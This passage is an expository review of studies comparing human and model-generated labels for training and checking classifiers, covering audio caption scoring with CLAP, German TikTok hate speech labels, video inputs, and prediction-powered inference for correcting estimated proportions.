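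CLAP is better at catching plain mistakes than at predicting which caption people prefer. In *CAF-Score*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested LAION-CLAP on pairs of captions from the *BRACE* (2025) benchmark. The model gave the higher score to the caption people preferred in 69% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When one caption had an altered noun, it scored the original higher 85% of the time. The MLLM Qwen3-Omni, which graded each caption after receiving the sound, got 68% on the first test and 98% on the second. An MLLM may therefore be a better choice for finding invented sounds, though it takes more computing time.

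### Relabelling the worst 1%

In *AuditoryHuM*, Zhong, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) used CLAP to decide which labels a person should redo. They wanted to recognise auditory scenes, such as traffic or a restaurant, so that a hearing aid could adjust its settings. Three small open models named the scenes in pairs of words, without a fixed list of categories. For each clip, a program kept the label with the highest Human-CLAP score.

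One person then relabelled the lowest-scoring 1% of clips, about 50 in the ADVANCE collection, by naming the most prominent sound in each. The annotator saw both the machine's label and its score, so a low score may have encouraged them to replace a label that was fine.

Zhong and colleagues scored the old and new labels for these clips with both versions of CLAP. The table gives the averages for labels from Qwen 2.5 Omni 3B, the best of the three models by Human-CLAP score.

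| Collection | Human-CLAP: machine label | Human-CLAP: human label | LAION-CLAP: machine label | LAION-CLAP: human label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADVANCE | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| AHEAD-DS | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| TAU 2019 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Human-CLAP gave the human labels clearly higher scores than the machine labels in all three collections, while LAION-CLAP scored them about the same. A developer who relied on LAION-CLAP would have concluded that human labeling added nothing. Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, since LAION-CLAP was trained on a lot of machine-written text and Human-CLAP was tuned on human ratings. They consider LAION-CLAP unsuitable for judging whether machine labels can replace human ones.

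However, the comparison somewhat favours Human-CLAP. These clips had the lowest Human-CLAP scores, and some of those scores were probably low by chance, so new labels would tend to score higher on Human-CLAP even if they were no better. The clips were not chosen by their LAION-CLAP scores, so this effect did not raise the LAION-CLAP scores of the human labels. A fairer test would have people label random clips without seeing the machine's answer, then score both labels with each model.

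### When the checker shares the labeller's mistakes

The more general problem is that the checker can share the annotator's mistakes. Suppose both learned from captions that describe rain on a roof as frying food. The annotator may then label a clip of rain "frying", and the checker may give that label a high score. Their agreement adds no independent evidence that the label is correct. Several models that vote on a label can also share mistakes.

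LAION-CLAP's training data makes this a real risk. About 1.9 million of its 2.5 million clips came from AudioSet, and Wu and colleagues had a language model turn those clips' labels into sentences. People had confirmed the labels, so LAION-CLAP may have learned the language model's style more than its mistakes. It could also have learned to overlook sounds missing from AudioSet's labels, because captions made from those labels leave them out too.

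The check in *AudioSetCaps* was circular. It used LAION-CLAP to score new captions for AudioSet clips, but LAION-CLAP had probably been trained on many of the same clips, with captions made from the old labels. If a caption scored lower than the clip's original label, the pipeline generated another. The captions that passed were still rated no better than the labels they were meant to enrich. At least five people rated each of 79 clips, and the average was 3.70 out of 5 for the new captions and 3.81 for AudioSet's plain labels.

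But training on machine-written text does not always produce a worse checker. In *SonicCaps*, Lahrichi, Ferras and colleagues (2026) trained a CLAP model on captions written by Qwen3-Omni. They asked 25 listeners to rate pairs of captions and compared the differences in rating with those in CLAP score. The rank correlation was 0.32 for their model and −0.07 for LAION-CLAP. The listeners also rated Qwen3-Omni's captions above human-written ones, mostly because they were more detailed.

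But the captions in this test included the kind the new model had trained on. A checker that simply favoured Qwen3-Omni's detailed style would also have agreed with the listeners, yet it might miss invented sounds. The listeners reported these much less often in the human-written captions from AudioCaps.

Evaluation can also be circular when developers use the same score to choose labels and to evaluate them. Zhong and colleagues report an average Human-CLAP score of 0.61 for their ADVANCE labels, compared with 0.25 for the labels supplied with the collection. Some of that difference arose because they had kept the highest-scoring label for each clip. The supplied labels also described where the recording was made, which may not be clear from the sound.

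Zhong and colleagues tested each student model on the kind of labels it had trained on, so the scores show how easily a student can learn each set of labels, not which set is more accurate. With the new labels, which they had grouped into five or six clusters per collection, accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.84 on ADVANCE but fell from 0.98 to 0.89 on AHEAD-DS and from 0.95 to 0.75 on TAU 2019.

### Ranking labels and estimating errors

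A checker can be useful for ranking labels even if its scores are only loosely related to the labels' accuracy. *Addressing Missing Labels in Large-Scale Sound Event Recognition Using a Teacher-Student Framework* (2020) describes using a classifier to flag labels that were probably missing from AudioSet, so that training could ignore them. Most of the improvement came from ignoring the most suspicious cases, which made up less than 1% of the total. Critic models that send doubtful labels to people work on the same principle.

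Zhong and colleagues estimate that ranking saved 96.1% of the human work on ADVANCE. Their annotator relabelled the 200 lowest-scoring clips in 1.1 hours, whereas all 5,075 would have taken 28.2 hours. By the end of those 200, new human labels scored little higher on Human-CLAP than the machine labels did. The remaining machine labels may have been good, or Human-CLAP's scores may no longer have separated good labels from bad ones. Nobody checked the other 4,875 labels, so the saving is real only if they were good enough to keep.

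Reviewing only the labels that a checker ranks as most suspect cannot give the true error rate. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a checker flags 900 labels, of which 600 are wrong. A person who reviews all the flagged labels will find an error rate of 67%, far above the true 10%. After those corrections, 400 wrong labels remain among the 9,100 that the checker passed. If the person also checked a random sample of 200 passed labels, they would find about nine wrong and could estimate an error rate of roughly 4% among the passed labels.

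## Hate speech classifiers trained on human and on model labels

A downstream evaluation is needed to measure how much wrong labels affect the student model, since checking a random sample only shows how many there are. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) compares student models trained on human and on machine labels more thoroughly than any project described so far. The models detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments.

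### The comments and their labels

The comments came from the official accounts of six German political parties and date from January 2024 to September 2025. Removing duplicates, emoji-only comments and comments in other languages left 277,902. The open language model Llama 3.3 then picked out 25,974 that appeared to be about immigration.

Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of these by answering whether the comment refers to immigrants, refugees or immigration policy and whether it portrays these people negatively. A comment counts as hostile only if both answers are yes. A single worker labelled each of 3,800 comments, which became the human training set. Three or six workers labelled each of the other 1,200, and the majority vote became the gold label. Hakimi and colleagues used 15% of the gold set to decide when to stop training each student, so even the students trained on machine labels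 needed some human labels. The remaining 1,020 or so comments were the test set.

The workers often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 on the 200 comments that six people labelled in a pilot, and 0.43 on the 950 that three people labelled later. They agreed more on whether a comment was about immigration (0.57 to 0.59) than on whether it was negative (0.43 to 0.49). In the main round, one worker flagged 37% of comments as hostile, while three others flagged 16% or 17%.

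An independent expert relabelled 120 gold comments without seeing the workers' labels and agreed with the majority on 88.3% (Wilson interval 81% to 93%). Agreement was 96.3% where the workers were unanimous and 71.8% where they were divided. The majority labels are thus a decent reference, although about one in eight is open to dispute.

GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3.5 labelled the whole pool, using the same two questions and written guidelines as the workers. GPT-5.2 returned a valid answer for every comment. Hakimi and colleagues then trained four small pretrained language models, known as encoders, on each set of labels. They trained each encoder ten times per set, with different random seeds.

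The GPT-5.2 labels cost $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. Hakimi and colleagues estimate that the 3,800 human training labels cost $316, which is probably too high. They divided the full human bill of $416 evenly across 5,000 comments, but the gold comments took more than half of the workers' 8,150 judgements. If every judgement cost the same, the training labels cost $194. That is about seven times the cost of the GPT-5.2 labels, rather than eleven, and GPT-5.2 produced nearly seven times as many labels.

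### Label quality and label volume

The table gives the students' macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for hostile comments and the F1 score for other comments. The machine-labelled sets of 3,800 contain the same comments as the human training set.

| Training labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,800 from crowd workers | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.732 |
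| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 | 0.739 |
| About 25,000 from GPT-5.2 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| 3,800 from Qwen3.5 | 0.708 | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.692 | 0.710 |
| About 25,000 from Qwen3.5 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 | 0.735 |

Classifiers trained on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels beat those trained on human labels on three of the four encoders. With equal numbers of labels, the two groups performed equally well on every encoder except ModernGBERT, so a GPT-5.2 label was about as useful for training as a label from one crowd worker. Qwen3.5's labels were worse, lowering classifier scores by about two points on average. Training on the full set added about one point for GPT-5.2 and two and a half for Qwen3.5, which was just enough for the classifiers trained on Qwen3.5's labels to match those trained on human labels.

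These differences are small, and the test set contains only about 220 hostile comments, so a gap of a point or two could depend on which comments happened to be in it. Identical training runs differed by almost a point in the Tamil project, but that kind of noise matters less here because each score is the average of ten runs.

The additional GPT-5.2 labels unexpectedly lowered german-bert's score from 0.736 to 0.718, possibly because a single run failed. The 40 runs on the full GPT-5.2 set have a standard deviation of 0.053, compared with 0.018 for Qwen3.5. A student that labelled every comment harmless would score about 0.44, and one such run among german-bert's ten would explain both the low average and the wide spread. The other nine would average about 0.75, and GPT-5.2's labels would then give higher scores on all four encoders.

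Hakimi and colleagues did not train students on 25,000 human labels, which would have cost between $1,300 and $2,100. Those students might well have scored higher than any in the table. The result therefore supports spending a small budget on machine labels rather than human ones, but it does not show that machine labels are better in general.

Whether human or model labels train the better classifier also depends on how good the human labels are. In the study of cybersecurity tweets, human labels gave better results at equal volume, but Kurniawan and colleagues had two specialists label each tweet, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. The TikTok training labels came from one crowd worker each, on a question that divided the workers. Majority votes of three workers would have been more reliable, but the same money would have paid for labels on only a third as many comments.

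Earlier results were less favourable to machine labels. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) found that student models trained on GPT-4's labels did slightly worse across 14 text classification tasks than those trained on human labels. Adding more labels also cannot make up for a weak annotator. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025), students trained on a small model's labels reached 66% accuracy on an e-commerce task, compared with 96% for human labels. Students trained on machine labels also stopped improving sooner as the training set grew.

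The TikTok study covers only one task in one language. Pangakis and Wolken (2025), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, found that the quality of GPT-4's labels varied significantly between tasks, even within a single dataset. A developer with another task would need to repeat at least the comparison with gold labels.

### Active learning on a small budget

Active learning is an older way to reduce the number of human labels needed. The developer trains a student on a few labelled items, has people label the items that would improve it the most, and trains it again. Hakimi and colleagues started with 30 comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds, for a total of 530. They simulated the process by revealing labels they had already collected.

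The best of the four selection methods, called entropy, picks the comments on which the student's probability is closest to 50%. Hakimi and colleagues averaged its macro-F1 over all rounds and compared the average with that of random selection. With human labels, the difference ranged from −0.007 to +0.026 across the four encoders, and with GPT-5.2's labels from −0.002 to +0.014. Another method, Core-Set, picks comments unlike those already labelled. It did worse than random selection for every encoder and every annotator in that comparison.

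Hakimi and colleagues calculate that the 530 human labels cost $44. Student models trained on human labels selected by entropy ended with an average macro-F1 of 0.707, compared with 0.691 for random selection. GPT-5.2 labels for the whole pool cost less than $44 and gave 0.750. Even the 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels, which cost about $4, gave 0.739.

However, active learning had little room to help here, because Llama had already removed the comments that were not about immigration, and Hakimi and colleagues had selected the 5,000 to include extra hostile ones. Perhaps 2% of the original 277,902 comments are hostile. A random sample of 530 would contain about ten hostile comments, and a method that found more could help a lot. A cheap model can also do that search, as Llama did here. In a survey, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025, *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*) found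 that researchers expect active learning to remain relevant and to benefit from language models.

### One question or two

Hakimi and colleagues adopted the two questions because a single question had produced inconsistent labels from people. Ten crowd workers who were asked only whether each comment was anti-immigrant had low agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175. They were inconsistent about whether to count criticism of immigration policy as hostility.

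GPT-5.2 also did worse with a single question. The table compares four versions of the machine labels with the human labels on the 5,000 comments, of which people flagged 22.8%. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two and that percentage.

| Annotator | Comments flagged | Agreement with people | Flags that people confirmed | People's flags that it found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
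| GPT-5.2, one question | 40.0% | 76.0% | 49% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2, two questions | 28.1% | 82.6% | 60% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5, two questions | 37.3% | 77.6% | 51% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5, two questions, no reasoning | 38.9% | 76.0% | 48% | 83% |

The two questions removed many false alarms, but GPT-5.2 then missed 27% of the comments that people had flagged, up from 15%. Which version is better depends on whether a false alarm or a missed comment does more harm.

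The sample overstates how often GPT-5.2 raises false alarms when asked a single question. Hakimi and colleagues chose the 5,000 comments so that about 40% would be ones GPT-5.2 had flagged with that question, compared with 30% in the whole pool, so the sample contains too many of its false alarms. Reweighting to the pool's proportions suggests that people would have flagged about 19% of all the comments. GPT-5.2 flagged 30% with one question and 22% with two, so using two questions is still a large improvement and brings the total close to the estimate for people.

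The two prompts differed in more than the number of questions. The single-question prompt's definition of an anti-immigrant comment included opposition to "immigration policies", so GPT-5.2 was partly following its instructions when it flagged a complaint about policy. The two-question prompt also gave the guidelines in German and asked for a short reason for each answer. Any of these changes could have helped, and Hakimi and colleagues did not test them separately.

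The two-question instructions helped the student classifiers most when labels were few. With 3,800 labels, students trained on the single question's labels averaged 0.706, about three points below those trained on the two-question labels. With 25,000, the averages were 0.745 for the single question and 0.750 for the two-question version. Hakimi and colleagues write in their abstract that only the two-question version gave machine labels their advantage over human ones. Their appendix does not quite support this, because with all 25,000 labels the single question's students also beat the human-trained ones on three of four encoders.

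The mix of errors still differed. Students trained on the single question's labels made 2.8 to 3.7 false alarms for every hostile comment they missed, compared with 1.9 to 2.4 for those trained on labels from two questions and 1.9 to 2.7 for those trained on human labels. A moderation team would notice that difference even if the macro-F1 scores were equal.

Written reasoning made less difference than the instructions. Qwen3.5's labels would cost about $73 on rented processors with reasoning and $7 without, but the scores of students trained on the full data differed by at most 0.008. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5 flagged slightly more comments that people had not flagged.

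Instructions can also cause the opposite error. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a benchmark of Bengali social media posts, describes instructions that led models to use too few of the available categories. Student models trained on these labels became less sensitive to rare categories.

### Comments on border control

Hakimi and colleagues grouped the comments by topic with clustering software, which showed where the remaining errors were. The table gives the share of comments flagged in five of the 22 topics.

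| Topic (comments labelled by people) | People | GPT-5.2, one question | GPT-5.2, two questions | Qwen3.5, two questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welfare and economic competition (293) | 33% | 62% | 34% | 49% |
| Angela Merkel, her party and 2015 (218) | 18% | 44% | 39% | 43% |
| Criminal violence (66) | 44% | 65% | 48% | 68% |
| Border control (51) | 33% | 78% | 82% | 88% |
| Islam (38) | 66% | 87% | 63% | 92% |

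The two-question version almost completely corrected GPT-5.2's labels for comments about welfare. For comments about Islam, it flagged nearly the same share as people did, but often chose different comments, and its agreement with people fell from 68% to 50%. A developer who compared only the shares flagged would have concluded that the labels for comments about Islam had improved.

Every version over-flagged comments on border control, by 45 to 63 percentage points. The topic has only 51 human-labelled comments, but the gap is too large to be due to chance, since the Wilson interval for the human rate is 22% to 47%. Many of the comments that GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged when using one question were aimed at politicians. In one, the commenter asked who had caused the events of 2015, when large numbers of refugees came to Germany.

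The guidelines may be part of the cause. The second question lists calls for stricter borders among the signs that a comment portrays immigrants negatively. A model that applies this literally will flag a comment that merely asks when border controls will start. The crowd workers read the same guidelines but usually did not apply them that way. They also hardly agreed with each other on this topic, with an alpha of 0.06 on the 13 gold comments about it. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from the topic. Deleting the phrase about stricter borders and relabelling the 51 comments would test whether the guidelines contribute, and would cost about five cents.

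The student classifiers trained on machine labels learned the error. Border control's share of their false alarms was four to five times its share of the test set, compared with 2.4 times for those trained on human labels. Only about 11 test comments concern the topic, so leaving them out changes macro-F1 by at most 0.004. Someone who wanted to use the classifier to study the border debate would therefore not notice the problem from an overall score.

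A researcher who relied on the model labels might also report a difference between parties that the human labels barely show. People flagged 24.3% of comments under the videos of the centre-right CDU/CSU and 23.3% under those of the far-right AfD. With two questions, GPT-5.2 flagged 31.7% and 28.1%, and the other versions also flagged a larger share under the CDU/CSU's videos.

Over-flagging also occurs outside this dataset. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested a model as a judge of hate speech on texts with human labels. The model flagged 748 texts that people had labeled not hateful and missed 270 that people had labeled hateful.

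### Why people confirmed only 60% of GPT-5.2's flags

GPT-5.2's labels trained the best students, although people confirmed only about 60% of the comments it flagged with two questions. The workers confirmed each other's flags no more often. On the gold comments, two workers agreed 80% of the time, and each flagged a little under a quarter of the comments. When one worker flagged a comment, another would therefore have flagged it about 58% of the time. The two figures are roughly comparable because most of the human labels in the comparison with GPT-5.2 were each based on one worker's judgment.

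This fits the result at equal volume, where students trained on GPT-5.2's labels did about as well as those trained on single human labels. Both sets of labels contain many disputed flags. With 25,000 labels, a student can average out more of the random ones, but not systematic ones such as those on border control.

The students' scores are modest despite their lead. GPT-5.2's own labels have a macro-F1 of about 0.77 when measured against the human labels for the 5,000 comments, the same as the best student's score on the gold set. Half the weight in macro-F1 goes to harmless comments, which are easier to classify. On other tasks, students have outperformed their annotators. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites media bias classifiers that beat the models that labelled their training data by 5% to 9% on a correlation measure.

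The expert's labels offer some evidence that the crowd workers were right about the disputed flags, at least for Qwen3.5, although some of the flags might still be correct. The expert disagreed with Qwen3.5 on 29 of the 120 comments, and in 26 of those cases Qwen3.5 had flagged a comment that the expert considered harmless. According to the expert's notes, some of these comments did not clearly refer to immigrants, and others supported restricting immigration without insulting anyone.

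Hakimi and colleagues also checked whether the students' ranking depended on treating a divided vote as a certain answer. They replaced each gold label with a probability:

probability of hostile = (votes for hostile + 1) / (number of voters + 2)

If two of three workers flagged a comment, it counts as 60% hostile, and a student classifier that flags it is scored as 0.6 of a correct flag and 0.4 of a false alarm. With this scoring, the same three encoders still performed better when trained on GPT-5.2's full set of labels than on the human labels. A second method, which estimates how reliable each worker is, gave the same result.

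Another strength of the gold labels is that the workers did not see the model's answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that models score significantly higher when the reference labels come from people who reviewed the models' suggestions. GPT-5.2 influenced which comments were in the gold set, but not how people labelled them.

### Errors made with high confidence

The students trained on machine labels were more confident in their errors than those trained on human labels. The table shows the share of each student's errors made with confidence above 0.90.

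| Training labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,800 from crowd workers | 7.7% | 13.8% | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| About 25,000 from GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 29.7% | 11.3% | 18.3% |
| About 25,000 from Qwen3.5 | 29.4% | 25.9% | 38.6% | 21.0% |

If moderators reviewed every comment on which a classifier's confidence was 0.90 or lower, they would see 86% to 98% of the errors made by classifiers trained on human labels. They would see 70% to 89% of the errors for classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 61% to 79% for those trained on Qwen3.5's.

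As with emotion labels, the cause could be that single labels from different people keep a student model's confidence low on divisive items, while a model's more uniform labels raise it. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) supports the part about human labels. Students trained on individual annotators' labels had a calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.019, the same as students trained on the full distribution of answers, compared with 0.082 for students trained on majority-vote labels.

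However, Hakimi and colleagues compared the confidence of students trained on the 3,800 human labels only with that of students trained on the full machine-labelled sets. Students trained on more examples may become more confident whether people or models labelled the examples. Confidence scores for the students trained on 3,800 machine labels would have separated the effect of the label source from that of the number of examples.

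The fixed threshold also makes the comparison incomplete. A student that is rarely confident sends moderators more of its correct answers as well as more of its errors. The study does not report how many comments fall below 0.90 for each student, so the moderators' workload is unknown. A fairer test would give moderators the same number of comments from each student, starting with the least confident, and count the errors they found.

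If the student's confidence is too high but still ranks the comments well, the developer can rescale it on the gold set or change the training labels. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) asked models to score text on 14 measures and state their confidence in each score. The stated confidence was unreliable. But when the researchers used it to spread each training label over several possible scores, the student's calibration error was on average 43% lower than that of the models' stated confidence.

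Spreading the labels this way does not necessarily teach the student where people disagree. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, trained small classifiers on images of ambiguous digits. Classifiers trained on the spread of human answers were uncertain about the same images as people, while those trained on a model's probabilities were not. The model's most likely label also differed from the human majority on about a third of the images.

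## Short videos: cheaper inputs and correcting estimates with human labels

Video is expensive to label because the model has to process pictures as well as words. If a developer sends one frame per second, the cost also grows with the length of the video. *Paying for Too Many Tokens?* (Zhu and Gligorić, 2026) tested cheaper inputs on two sets of 900 short videos. It also checked whether counts and comparisons based on the labels were correct, such as those a developer makes when reporting or rebalancing the make-up of a training set.

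### Transcript, frames or both

The first set consisted of clips of one to six seconds from MELD, the "Friends" collection. The task was to label a named character's sentiment as positive, negative or neutral. The second set consisted of TikTok videos with a median length of 46 seconds, and the task was to pick the creator's hashtag from a list of 18 that included "dance", "food" and "travel".

GPT-4o-mini, an older, cheap OpenAI model, labelled each video from the transcript alone, from frames alone, or from the transcript and a grid, which is a single picture made up of 9 or 16 frames in order. None of the inputs included sound.

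| Input | Sitcom accuracy | Sitcom kappa | TikTok accuracy | TikTok kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript only | 61.0% | 0.398 | 71.3% | 0.696 |
| Frames only | 44.2% | 0.139 | 71.2% | 0.695 |
| Transcript and 9 frames, evenly spaced | 53.0% | 0.365 | 83.4% | 0.825 |
| Transcript and 16 frames, evenly spaced | 57.1% | 0.360 | 82.4% | 0.814 |
| Transcript and 9 frames, at scene changes | 56.7% | 0.350 | 82.7% | 0.816 |
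| Transcript and 16 frames, at scene changes | 58.9% | 0.371 | 81.9% | 0.808 |

For TikTok videos, transcripts and frames helped the model recognise different topics. It recognised 32% of the dance videos from the transcript and 66% from the frames, but 93% of the food videos from the transcript and 75% from the frames. With both, it did about 11 to 12 points better overall than with either one.

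On the sitcom clips, the transcript alone scored highest, though its two-point lead over the best grid is within the margin of error. The prompt may also have lowered the grids' scores, because it required the model to answer "N/A" if the named character was not visible in the frames, even when the transcript made the sentiment obvious. If those answers counted as mistakes, a prompt that let the model rely on the transcript in such cases might have eliminated the difference.

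Three newer models showed a similar pattern when tested on 100 videos from each set. All three did better on the TikTok videos with a grid, while GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.3 did best on the sitcom clips with the transcript alone.

Choosing frames at scene changes instead of spacing them evenly made little difference. The software compared the brightness of consecutive frames and took frames from around the largest changes. On the sitcom clips, this scored 1.8 points higher than even spacing with 16 frames (95% range −0.7 to 4.2), but on TikTok it scored slightly lower.

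### What a grid saves

Sending GPT-4o-mini a TikTok video as one picture, a grid of 16 frames, used an average of 47,665 tokens, or $0.007. Sending one frame per second as separate pictures used an average of 2.3 million tokens, or $0.34. OpenAI counts up to about 48,000 tokens per picture, however many frames it contains, so a developer who sends 62 separate frames pays for 62 pictures.

Models that accept video directly use far fewer tokens. Gemini used 15,774 tokens for the average full video and 2,332 for a 16-frame grid, or 14.8% as many. On the 100 videos that Zhu and Gligorić labelled using both inputs, Gemini scored 87% with a kappa of 0.860 for each input.

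They summarise the result more cautiously, as a grid that comes within about 0.05 kappa of full video at about 15% of the token cost. Those two figures come from different comparisons. The kappa gap is between GPT-4o-mini with a grid (0.806) and Gemini with the full video, so it reflects the choice of model rather than the loss of frames. Still, a test on only 100 videos could easily have missed a real loss of a few points.

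Grids also save little money. At the batch price of $0.15 per million tokens from the first cost example, 10,000 videos would cost about $3.50 as grids and $24 in full, while 200 human labels at 20 cents each would cost $40. Grids matter more for millions of videos or an expensive model. For videos under about nine seconds, such as the sitcom clips, a grid would cost Gemini users more than the video itself.

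### How accurate labels can reverse a finding

Zhu and Gligorić used the sitcom labels to test whether main characters express each sentiment more often than supporting characters. For negative sentiment, a logistic regression on the human labels gave a coefficient of 0.27, meaning that the odds were about 31% higher for main characters. The labels from the transcript, the most accurate set, gave −0.43, or odds 35% lower. That result was statistically significant (p = 0.038), so a researcher relying on those labels would have wrongly concluded that main characters express negative sentiment less often.

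The human coefficient probably comes from more than these 900 clips, because its p-value of below 0.001 implies a standard error under about 0.08, compared with 0.21 for the model's coefficient. But the two coefficients are about three standard errors apart, so a difference in clips is unlikely to explain the reversal.

Labelling errors can reverse a comparison between two groups when they are more common in one group than in the other. Suppose main and supporting characters have equal numbers of lines, and 35% of the main characters' lines and 30% of the supporting characters' lines are actually negative. The table compares two hypothetical labellers.

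| | Labeller A | Labeller B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative lines found, main characters | 70% | 65% |
| Negative lines found, supporting characters | 70% | 80% |
| Other lines wrongly called negative | 20% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 77% | 84% |
| Measured share, main characters | 37.5% | 29.3% |
| Measured share, supporting characters | 35.0% | 31.0% |

Labeller A makes more mistakes, but at the same rate in both groups, so the difference shrinks from 5 points to 2.5 without changing direction. Labeller B is more accurate but misses more of the main characters' negative lines, perhaps because those lines are more often sarcastic, and this reverses the difference.

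Zhu and Gligorić suggest that the scripts give main characters more emotionally varied dialogue, so the verbal cues the model relies on vary with the character's role. This is plausible, but they did not test it. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states more generally that a regression on machine labels is unbiased only if the labelling errors are unrelated to the variables being studied. Different models also make different errors, so the finding can depend on which model the researcher picked.

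Model labels can also give a wrong estimate of how common a category is. Using the 16-frame grid with scene changes, the model labeled 10.7% of the TikTok videos "funnyvideos", while creators had used that hashtag on 5.0%. The published accuracy figures imply that the model chose the label for 96 videos and matched the creator's hashtag on 32 of them. Zhu and Gligorić treated the creator's hashtag as the correct answer, but some of the other 64 videos may well have been funny, since a creator can tag a funny video of a dog "dogs" instead.

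If a developer saw 96 videos labeled funny and randomly deleted 51 of them to bring the topic down to its intended share, about 17 of those deleted would actually be funny. The true share of funny videos would fall from 5.0% to 3.3%, although the dataset would look balanced based on its labels.

### Correcting a proportion

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small random sample of human labels to correct an estimate based on many machine labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name, but survey statisticians had long used the same formula for averages, calling it the "difference estimator".

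For a proportion, write 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. Then:

corrected share = machine share in the full set + average of (human label − machine label) in the sample

Subtracting the machine label from the human label gives −1 for a false positive, +1 for a false negative and 0 for a correct label. Over the full set, the average of these differences equals the human share minus the machine share, so adding it to the machine share gives the human share. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of that average, however poor the machine labels are.

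The variance has two parts, one for each term:

variance = (variance of machine labels / N) + (variance of the differences / n)

Here N is the number of machine labels and n is the number that people check. Suppose a model labels 10,000 clips and marks 12% as positive. People check 400 at random and find 12 false positives and 4 false negatives. The average difference, human label minus machine label, is (4 − 12) / 400 = −2%, so the corrected share of positives is 10%.

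The differences have a variance of 16/400 − 0.02² = 0.0396, and dividing by 400 gives 0.000099. The machine labels have a variance of 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056, and dividing by 10,000 gives 0.000011. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these two figures, or 1.05 percentage points. If the developer only wants the share in these 10,000 clips, the machine share is known exactly, so only the first figure is needed and the standard error is about 1.0 percentage points.

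The 400 human labels alone would also give an estimate of 10%, but with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 1.5 points. The 95% range is therefore 7.9% to 12.1% with PPI and 7.1% to 12.9% without it. Matching PPI's precision with human labels alone would take about 820 labels.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the estimated number of positive clips but not the individual labels. The developer learns that about 200 too many clips are marked positive, but not which ones, so a student model trained on the labels will still learn the errors.

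### Wide intervals in the video study

Zhu and Gligorić applied PPI to the TikTok labels with 100 human-checked videos. Every hashtag's true share fell within its 95% interval, and the estimate for "funnyvideos" dropped from 10.7% to 7.0%. The interval for "funnyvideos" ran from 3.1% to 11.0%, or about 4 points either way. That is close to the roughly 4.3 points either way that 100 human labels alone would give for a topic with a true share of 5%.

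The correction also moved many good estimates further from the truth. Of the 18 estimates, nine got closer, eight got worse and one stayed equally far away. The average error fell only slightly, from 1.06 points to 0.99. With only 100 checks, PPI mostly fixed the two largest errors and added noise to estimates that were already close. However, it also gives a range that usually contains the true value, whereas the raw labels alone don't show that the estimate for "funnyvideos" is off.

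The 95% intervals can be unreliable when there are too few human labels. In repeated trials with 80 human labels, the intervals for "travel" contained the true share only 80% of the time. The model missed 20 of the 54 travel videos. Those misses made up about 2% of the whole set, so about one in six samples of 80 videos would include none of them and make the model's labels look more accurate than they are. With 200 human labels, the intervals contained the true share at least 95% of the time for all three topics tested.

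For the sitcom comparison, PPI gave a coefficient of 0.19 for negative sentiment, with an interval from −1.0 to 1.5. This avoids the false conclusion, but the interval is so wide that it provides almost no information about the true coefficient. Zhu and Gligorić recommend at least 200 human labels for regressions. Even with that many, their estimates typically varied by 0.41 from sample to sample, more than the effect of 0.27 they were trying to detect.

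### When the correction gains nothing

If N is much larger than n, PPI helps only when the differences between human and machine labels vary less than the human labels themselves. Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate how low the machine's error rate must be for this to hold, assuming it is equally likely to mislabel a positive item as a negative one. The error rate must be below 25% if half the items are truly positive, and below about 9.5% if 10% are. In the second case, a labeller that is right 90% of the time would make the estimate less precise than the human sample alone.

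For rare categories, this means roughly that the machine must make fewer mistakes than there are true positives. In the worked example, it made 16 mistakes on a sample with 40 positives. Roblox's second voice classifier would not meet this condition in the earlier example, where it made about 140 mistakes on 10,000 clips containing 100 violations.

A later version called PPI++ tries to avoid this by multiplying the machine's contribution by a weight, λ:

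corrected share = human share in the sample + λ × (machine share in the full set − machine share in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels. When N is very large, the best λ is the covariance of the human and machine labels divided by the variance of the machine labels. In the example that is about 0.74, which lowers the standard error from 1.05 to about 0.93.

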